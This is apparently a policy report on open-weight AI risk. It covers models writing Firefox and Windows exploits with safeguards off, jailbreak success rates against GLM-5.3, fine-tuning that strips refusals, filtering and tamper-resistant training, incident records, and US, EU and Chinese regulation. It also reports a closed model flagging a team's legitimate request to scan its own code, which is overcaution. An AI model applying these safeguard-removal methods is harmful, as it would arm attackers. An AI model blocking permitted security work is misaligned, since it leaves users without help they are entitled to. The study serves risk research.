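Anthropic reported a similar result for its own models in June, four months before Epoch AI's study. Xiao and colleagues gave 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs web-page code to several versions of Claude. With its safeguards off, Claude Mythos Preview turned eight of the patches into working exploits in about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 produced two exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each.

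Mythos Preview finished its first exploit within an hour. The Firefox version with that fix came out 18 days later. Mozilla has since moved to roughly weekly updates, so an attacker today would have less time to use such an exploit.

Mythos Preview also succeeded without source code. It used 21 patches to the core of Windows to build eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. The model triggered 13 of those 14, which suggests that ratings based on human effort are out of date.

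These results do not show whether Mythos Preview or GLM-5.3 is better at attacking Firefox. Anthropic tested only one component of the browser, while Epoch AI required the model to attack the whole browser and steal a file. The budgets and instructions also differed.

They differ more clearly in who can use the ability. Anthropic's researchers switched off safeguards that its customers cannot switch off. Fasano and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never succeeded against protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the techniques, so an outside group should repeat the comparison. Epoch AI's experience is consistent with the finding about GLM-5.3. Its researchers described their work as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider of the model refused or stopped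 them.

Strong safeguards also hinder defenders. The newsletter *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a software team's request to scan its own program for weaknesses. It also reports that Hugging Face turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 after closed models failed to help it respond to an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI. A company that relied only on closed models would have had to persuade a supplier to make an exception during the emergency.

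### Trials with novices in biology

Biology benchmarks test a model's knowledge, but not whether an untrained person could use its answers in a laboratory, where success depends on manual skill, equipment and recognising when something has gone wrong. Researchers test this more directly by giving one group of novices an AI model and another group only the internet, then comparing the groups' performance.

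Anthropic ran a small trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, in which participants spent up to two days writing plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude Opus 4 averaged about 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet.

A larger trial measured practical work and found much less benefit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes 153 novices who attempted laboratory tasks related to virology. Only 5.2% of the group with AI models completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The combined estimate was an improvement of about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit both a slight disadvantage and a substantial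 benefit.

A good written plan evidently does not guarantee success in the lab. But so few people in either group finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect on completion. Participants also had access only to models from mid-2025, and later models may be better at diagnosing practical mistakes.

Anthropic's trial tested closed models, and OpenAI tested gpt-oss on written questions rather than with novices in a laboratory. The results for closed models from 2025 still give some indication of what open models can do in 2026, because the best open models have caught up with that generation on general benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, was roughly level with GPT-5 in the US government's tests. But a model's general ability is an imperfect guide to its ability in biology, especially if its developer has removed hazardous material from the training data.

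A direct test would have researchers remove the refusals from a current open-weight model and give it to one group of novices. A second group would use a closed model with its safeguards in place, and a third would have only the internet. The difference in results between the first two groups would measure how much open weights help someone who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards.

### Safeguards built into the weights

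Users can switch off the filters on a model they download, so a developer that wants lasting safeguards has to build them into the weights. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data or use training methods that make later tampering difficult. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 unsolved problems with these and related methods.

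The best evidence for filtering training data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models with and without documents about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, far more than the dozens of steps that defeat most other protections. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, but it removed many harmless documents.

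OpenAI had much less success. It filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

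Casper and colleagues suggest that how well filtering works may depend on how developers do it. Removing a whole field of science seems to work better than removing a narrow topic, perhaps because a model can reconstruct the topic from related material. Developers rarely publish how much they removed, so it is difficult to explain why one attempt worked and another did not.

Filtering seems less promising for hacking than for biology. A model that can repair a security flaw must understand how the flaw works, and that knowledge is also useful to an attacker. Moonshot AI and Alibaba both say they removed hacking-related data from the training data of recent models, but Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate such closely linked abilities.

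O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous material given to them in the prompt. An attacker who already has the right documents, or who connects the model to a search tool, can therefore recover some of what the developer removed. Filtering is more useful against novices who would not know which documents to look for.

Casper and colleagues describe further problems with filtering training data at the scale of a frontier model. The data is in many languages, and a filter that works in English may miss the same material in another language. A developer may discover that a filter failed only after months of training, and would then have to start again. Larger models may also infer dangerous facts by combining harmless ones, and no theory yet predicts when this will happen.

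The second approach, tamper-resistant training, leaves the knowledge in the model but tries to make it hard to recover. The developer might imitate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights to make it less effective. A related method, called circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal calculations when they move towards a harmful answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that combining circuit breaking with filtering gave better protection than either alone, but no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied dangerous documents in the prompt.

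Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make tampering too expensive. This is still worthwhile, because a safeguard that takes $100,000 and a specialist team to remove would stop most individuals, though not a government. However, one successful attacker can publish the altered weights for anyone to download for free.

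Safeguards can also fail without an attacker. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents may therefore need to retest the model's safety.

### What the incident records contain

Developers of closed models publish reports on misuse they detect in customers' accounts. OpenAI has done so since 2024 and has described attackers who used its models to write deceptive messages or work on exploits. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic could reconstruct the campaign because every request had passed through its servers.

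Government records start with the organisations that were attacked. *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses. It Revealed Them* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as deceptive emails or the misuse of real accounts. The centre also found that most recent state-backed incidents involved known flaws rather than autonomous AI attacks.

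This shows that attackers had not yet needed much sophistication, but it is weaker evidence of whether AI helped them. In the Firefox tests, GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview also exploited known flaws. An investigator who finds that an intruder used a published flaw usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the exploit.

The clearest records of misuse of open models involve sexual images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Kapoor and colleagues had already found documented harm from sexual images of real people made without their consent. The images are evidence of misuse, so police and child-protection groups can count them without the model developer's help. Using a text model to plan a crime leaves no comparable trace.

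Some developers of open image models have responded with stronger safeguards. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports more than ten times fewer vulnerabilities to these and other kinds of misuse in its FLUX.2 models, based on outside evaluations. This ratio does not show how often the safeguards still fail, and older image generators remain available to anyone who finds the new ones too restrictive.

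Misuse of open text models is less well documented. Casper and colleagues cite research that found variants fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, which shows that people prepare open models for misuse. The thousands of models without safeguards are weaker evidence of misuse, because many users remove refusals for harmless reasons, such as writing fiction or doing security research.

### Brand's argument and the misuse nobody sees

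In June 2026 Brand, who wrote *The ATOM Report* with Lambert, argued that most recorded misuse involves closed models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports support this for recorded misuse of text models. If attackers mostly use closed models despite the risk of losing their accounts, restricting open weights would prevent less harm than its supporters expect. Attackers have an obvious reason to use closed models, since the best ones are more capable and don't require them to run expensive servers.

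The reply is that misuse of downloaded weights is much harder to see, because the developer cannot monitor private copies. Tse and colleagues add that the developer cannot trace an incident back to its source, or ensure that the model's output carries a hidden label, because users can remove whatever produces it. The number of recorded cases depends on both the amount of misuse and the chance of detection:

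recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that someone notices and reports

Suppose a year's records contain 40 incidents with closed models and 5 with open ones. If people notice 40% of incidents of either kind, there were 100 with closed models and about 12 with open ones, and Brand's conclusion holds. If they notice 40% of the closed cases but only 5% of the open ones, there were 100 of each. We can't tell from the records alone which is true.

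Closed services have a very large share of ordinary use, so they would probably account for most recorded misuse even if each user of an open model were more likely to be an attacker. Comparing the risks would require counting incidents per user or per token, and nobody has reliable figures for private copies of open models.

A lack of recorded incidents is not evidence of hidden misuse either. If every month without recorded incidents is explained by saying that the attacks were invisible, the claim of hidden misuse cannot be tested. Some misuse of open weights should leave traces. Police can find model files on seized computers, security firms sometimes recover an attacker's tools, and hosting companies can keep records of their customers' requests.

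Epoch AI's experiment suggests that companies hosting open-weight models are doing little to detect misuse. Its researchers accessed GLM-5.3 through providers and said their requests differed from a real attacker's only in being described as an exercise. No provider intervened. Better monitoring by hosts would not catch someone with a private server, but it would improve the record of misuse among the many people who cannot afford one.

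The months after the release of GLM-5.3 show how hard it is to learn from incidents as they happen. More than a month after the weights came out, Lambert wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, though with a clear increase in security incidents. He also pointed out that events could disprove predictions of unprecedented harm from open models.

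A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed within weeks. Some people called it "Black October", and the Wall Street Journal reported that emergency security teams were under strain. Lambert largely kept to his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and he thought "fine" might be the wrong word for the costly changes ahead. A disclosure usually means someone found a flaw and reported it, so the surge could partly reflect defenders using AI well. It could also give attackers more fixes to study. The disclosures do not show which models people used, and Lambert did not attribute the month's attacks to GLM-5.3.

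A month without reported attacks is weak evidence that a release was safe, because attackers need time to build tools and victims may take months to notice an intrusion. A year without them would be much stronger evidence, provided investigators had looked for signs that attackers were using open models. The tests, by contrast, can overstate the risk. Epoch AI's researchers worked offline, with no security team trying to stop them and no need to find a victim, so their success shows that GLM-5.3 can build such an attack but doesn't show how often criminals will manage to use one.

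## Laws and proposals on open weights

As of early December 2026, US law does not prohibit developers from publishing a model's weights, and Congress has not passed any of the bills that might restrict the most capable models. The European Union has binding rules, and it exempts many open releases from some of them. The exemptions do not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the EU presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Some open-weight models of 2026 are near or above that threshold. A government can enforce such rules against developers and hosting companies within its reach, but it has little power over weights published elsewhere.

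### The European Union's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places four basic duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market. The developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from only the first two duties.

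To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The Act requires less openness about training data than the Open Source Initiative's definition does, but the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that restrict use above a certain number of users or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

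DeepSeek's MIT licence meets this condition. Kimi K3's licence probably does not, because it requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI. The licences for Qwen3.8 and Muse Spark Open have similar terms. If the Commission follows its guidelines, the developers of these three models must provide full documentation regardless of how much compute they used.

The EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk mainly by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities. The developer of a model above that threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is less capable than expected for its compute. The developer must also test the model against deliberate attacks,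 reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

Some of these duties suit closed models better than open ones. Guarding the weights against theft achieves nothing once anyone can download them. Reporting incidents is also harder for a developer that cannot see how people use its model. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but for an open-weight model this would only remove the official download page.

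The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K2, have until August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are too new for this grace period.

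### Which open models cross the threshold

The table applies the standard estimate of six FLOP per active parameter per token. The last column uses 10²⁶, the threshold in the American FRONTIER bill.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | About 15.6 trillion | 4.1 trillion | 41 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
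| Kimi K3 | Undisclosed | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |
| Qwen3.8 | Undisclosed | 18 trillion | 175 trillion |
| Muse Spark Open | Undisclosed | 40 trillion | 397 trillion |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's final pre-training run comes out 3% below the EU threshold, a difference smaller than the likely error in the estimate. The Act also counts more than pre-training. Its total includes other work meant to improve the model before release, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning takes about eight FLOP per active parameter for each token that the model generates and then trains on. About 760 billion such tokens would therefore put V4-Pro over the threshold:

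(10²⁵ − 9.7 × 10²⁴) ÷ (8 × 49 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.6 × 10¹¹ tokens

DeepSeek trained several specialist models with reinforcement learning and then combined their skills in V4-Pro, so the training compute that counts under the law is probably above 10²⁵ FLOP, though only DeepSeek has the records to check.

Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold too, because pre-training alone would have crossed it with 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than the 15.5 trillion used for K2.

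### What the threshold misses

A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse guide to capability as training becomes more efficient. Training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, yet the model is far weaker than V4-Pro. In DeepSeek's own tests, the V4.1-Flash base model, which has at most 16 billion active parameters, performed about as well as the V4-Pro base model. If DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 33 trillion tokens, the run took 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. Moonshot AI claims a 2.5-fold efficiency gain from K2 to K3. If that is right, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models built like K2 would have to fall to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to cover equally good models built like K3.

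The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users. It can also change the threshold as training methods improve. Compute is still useful as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.

Compute is much less useful for regulating people who modify a published model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For V4-Pro, that would be about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning all of its active parameters on 100 million tokens would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of that threshold, and could be enough to remove the model's refusals. The one-third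 rule sensibly exempts a hospital that adapts a model to its own records, but it also exempts someone who removes the safeguards and publishes the result. Other laws may cover what people then do with that version.

### How US policy changed after 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. In July 2024 the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, decide in advance which signs would call for action, and keep the ability to restrict future models. The NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of existing alternatives, so its advice depended on the models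 and alternatives available in 2024.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Its AI Action Plan, issued in July 2025, encouraged open-weight models and let developers decide whether to publish their weights.

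The government became more willing to intervene in 2026, at first against closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers. It could not have cut off access so completely if it had published the weights.

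A June executive order also set up government testing of powerful models before release. Ramkumar (2026) reported in August, in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, that the resulting guidelines exempt American companies' open models. The guidelines call for companies to submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. The review is voluntary, but industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. This makes it hard for outsiders to check how officials decide what counts as state of the art.

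As Ramkumar describes it, the exemption depends on how a company releases its model, so it would cover even an American open model that reached the frontier. It was easy to defend that summer because the best American open models trailed the closed frontier. According to an account quoted in *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026), a representative of the open-model start-up Reflection AI had argued at a meeting in June for exemptions based on capability. Those would address the danger more directly, because they would exempt open models well behind the frontier but still require review of any that matched the best closed models.

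### Measures considered against Chinese models

Kimi K3's launch in July revived a debate within the administration about restricting Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, says officials were considering limits on government purchasing, cybersecurity warnings and other regulatory pressure instead of a full ban. The Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with listed foreign organisations.

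The article says that listing a developer would effectively block Americans from accessing its technology without a licence. That probably overstates the effect on open weights, since the list mainly controls what American companies supply to a listed organisation, not what they download from it. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and its GLM series was still among the five most used on the American marketplace OpenRouter in July 2026.

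Lambert predicted on 12 July that the government would most likely ban or indefinitely delay open-weight models clearly more capable than GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2, probably within six months. The government has not banned Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which have all been released since then. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in October that the administration had also not added Chinese open-weight developers to the Entity List over alleged distillation. Zhou instead describes a mixture of procurement bans, support for American open models and technical defences by companies. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing a conversation's history in ways that helped them extract Claude's reasoning.

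People also disagree about whether the government should act against distillation. Lambert accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture (rules that protect its own business) and argues that it should secure its API instead of asking for political help. Masnick (2026) similarly argues that Anthropic opposes a ban on open models while seeking to ban the distillation that makes them good. Anthropic would gain if its competitors lost access to Claude's outputs, but its concern could still be valid because distillation may also pass on dangerous skills.

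In November the administration was considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models, according to Reuters (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, would have to disclose this on its website. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. The rule would discourage well-known companies from using Chinese models, but it would do little to prevent misuse, because criminals would not comply.

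### The industry letter

In July 2026, 25 companies signed a letter opposing early restrictions on open weights, in a campaign organised by Nvidia. Masnick reports that OpenAI and Google signed within days, after their initial absence attracted attention, and that Anthropic did not sign. The signatures are useful evidence of how many businesses expect to lose from restrictions, but they provide little evidence about the risk of open weights.

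Other proposals would actively support open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, so that developers do not have to rely on Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights, which would protect developers from certain legal claims if they met set conditions. This could encourage testing if the conditions were demanding, but weak conditions would mostly shift the cost of harm from developers to victims.

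### How the bills in Congress treat published weights

A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system until they complied with a federal evaluation programme, and it counts open-source release as deployment, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

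The original version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed provisions on weights. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four other members, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, so these provisions may have changed.

The July bill defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which covers publishing its weights. It also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Meta sold access to Muse Spark 1.2 for ten weeks before it published the weights. If the bill had been law and Muse Spark had been large enough to fall under it, Meta would probably have had to assess the release of the weights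 separately. The requirement is sensible because an assessment of the hosted model would have relied on safeguards that the downloaded model lacks.

However, the bill would probably not cover today's open models, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Llama 3.1 405B used less than 40% of that amount, and Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it. The duties apply to each frontier model separately, so training one very large closed model would not bring a company's smaller models under the rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, took about a twentieth of the threshold.

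The duty to publish a safety framework also applies only to developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending across three years. Z.ai spent about 5.9 billion yuan (a little over $800 million) on R&D from 2023 to 2025, so it would have fallen just short of the spending threshold at the end of 2025. It has probably passed that threshold since.

The FRONTIER Act would let regulators raise the compute threshold but not lower it, according to the sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). If training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may need less compute than they do now, and Congress would have to pass a new law to cover any that fell below the threshold.

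The bill is stricter about the baseline for marginal risk. A developer may disregard information from its model that is already public in a similar form, but not if the public source is another general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore could not excuse its model for explaining a dangerous procedure by showing that earlier open models already explain it. However, another part of the bill limits weapons-related risk to help that is "not publicly available", and a developer might argue that help from existing open models is publicly available.

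Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, and they mention no special treatment for published weights. Approval before release suits open models well because the government can't prevent copying once the weights are published.

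The SAFE AI proposal from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy is still a draft. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before internal or external use, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The announcement from Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models but does not mention open weights. An emergency order could close a download page or stop American companies from hosting a model, but it could not disable copies that people had already downloaded.

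The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. For open weights, Congress would need to decide whether this covers copies that someone else has altered. Covering them may lead developers to stop publishing capable models, because they cannot control or insure against every modification, while excluding them would mean someone could escape the rule by making a trivial change. A middle course would be to hold the developer liable for failures it could have found by fine-tuning the model in its own tests before release.

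Most of the draft's provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Open-weight models currently lag the best closed models by three to eight months, so they would probably match today's best closed models before then.

A fourth bill conflicts more directly with open release. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed in July that developers of the most powerful systems must be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). No developer can do this to a copy on someone else's computer. If the requirement covered such copies, it would effectively ban publishing those models' weights.

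Congress is still debating, but California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's threshold is also 10²⁶ operations, so it excludes every open-weight model with a reliable compute estimate.

### Chinese policy

Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI in July 2026, the same month as the industry letter. The commitment makes it politically safer for Chinese developers to keep publishing models, but it does not oblige any company to release a particular model, and the government could reverse it.

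State media also defended Chinese open models against American restrictions. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), published in the Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who said that a ban would expose weaknesses in American AI without stopping China's progress. Because the Global Times is a state newspaper, the article is better evidence of the position Beijing wants to promote than of a ban's likely effects.

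Chinese law regulates services more closely than weights. Rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public in China to control its content, and many must register with the authorities. The rules do not apply to developers that offer no such service in China, though most large developers also run chatbots there. The government could also restrict published weights. It already limits exports of some algorithms, and it used that power during the dispute over the sale of TikTok.

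The clearest limits since July have come from companies. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for safety work, Moonshot AI removed hacking-related data from K3.1 Pro's training, and Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. Officials may have privately encouraged some of these decisions, but commercial motives and the companies' own safety concerns are enough to explain them.

### What a national rule can reach

Uko (2026) notes in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make an American ban nearly impossible to enforce. The Kimi K3 download would fit on a 2-terabyte hard drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about three and a half hours. Lambert adds that if China does not impose the same ban, a malicious user can still get the model easily, while law-abiding companies lose it. He thinks that only a global agreement could limit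 the progress of open models and that governments are not close to one.

The possible measures differ in whom they bind and what they do about existing copies.

| Measure | Who must comply | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Testing or approval before release | Developers within the government's reach | None |
| Procurement limits | Government agencies | Ends official use only |
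| Public disclosure | American companies that use the model | Discourages open commercial use |
| Rules for hosting companies | Companies that sell access to the model | Limits use by people without their own chips |
| Chip controls | Chip sellers and data centres | Limits large-scale use of the biggest models |

Rules for developers, such as requiring staged release, matter most for the first open model with a dangerous ability. In late 2026 the leading open-weight models were mostly Chinese, so American rules on release would have applied mainly to less capable models, such as Muse Spark Open and Ergo.

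Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Chips are the most obvious chokepoint. If losing access to rented chips abroad slowed Moonshot AI's releases as much as the company reportedly expects, defenders would have longer to prepare for each new model. However, chip controls do not affect the models it has already released, and companies can respond by training more efficiently.

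Regulating hosts is a better way to control existing models, particularly the largest, which most people can use only through a host. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment suggests that hosts could do more to detect misuse. Requiring hosts to identify customers and look for signs of attacks would preserve ordinary access to open models, whereas banning them from hosting Chinese models would also cut off defenders who rely on those models.

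Control over hosts has limits too, because a customer turned away in one country may find a provider in another. The United States might extend its rules by attaching conditions to the chips that foreign data centres buy, as it already does for some chips that serve Chinese companies. Neither approach would stop a criminal group with its own server, or an individual using a model small enough to run on a graphics card. If small models keep catching up with larger ones as quickly as they did in 2025, controls on hosting may delay access to a given ability by only about a year.
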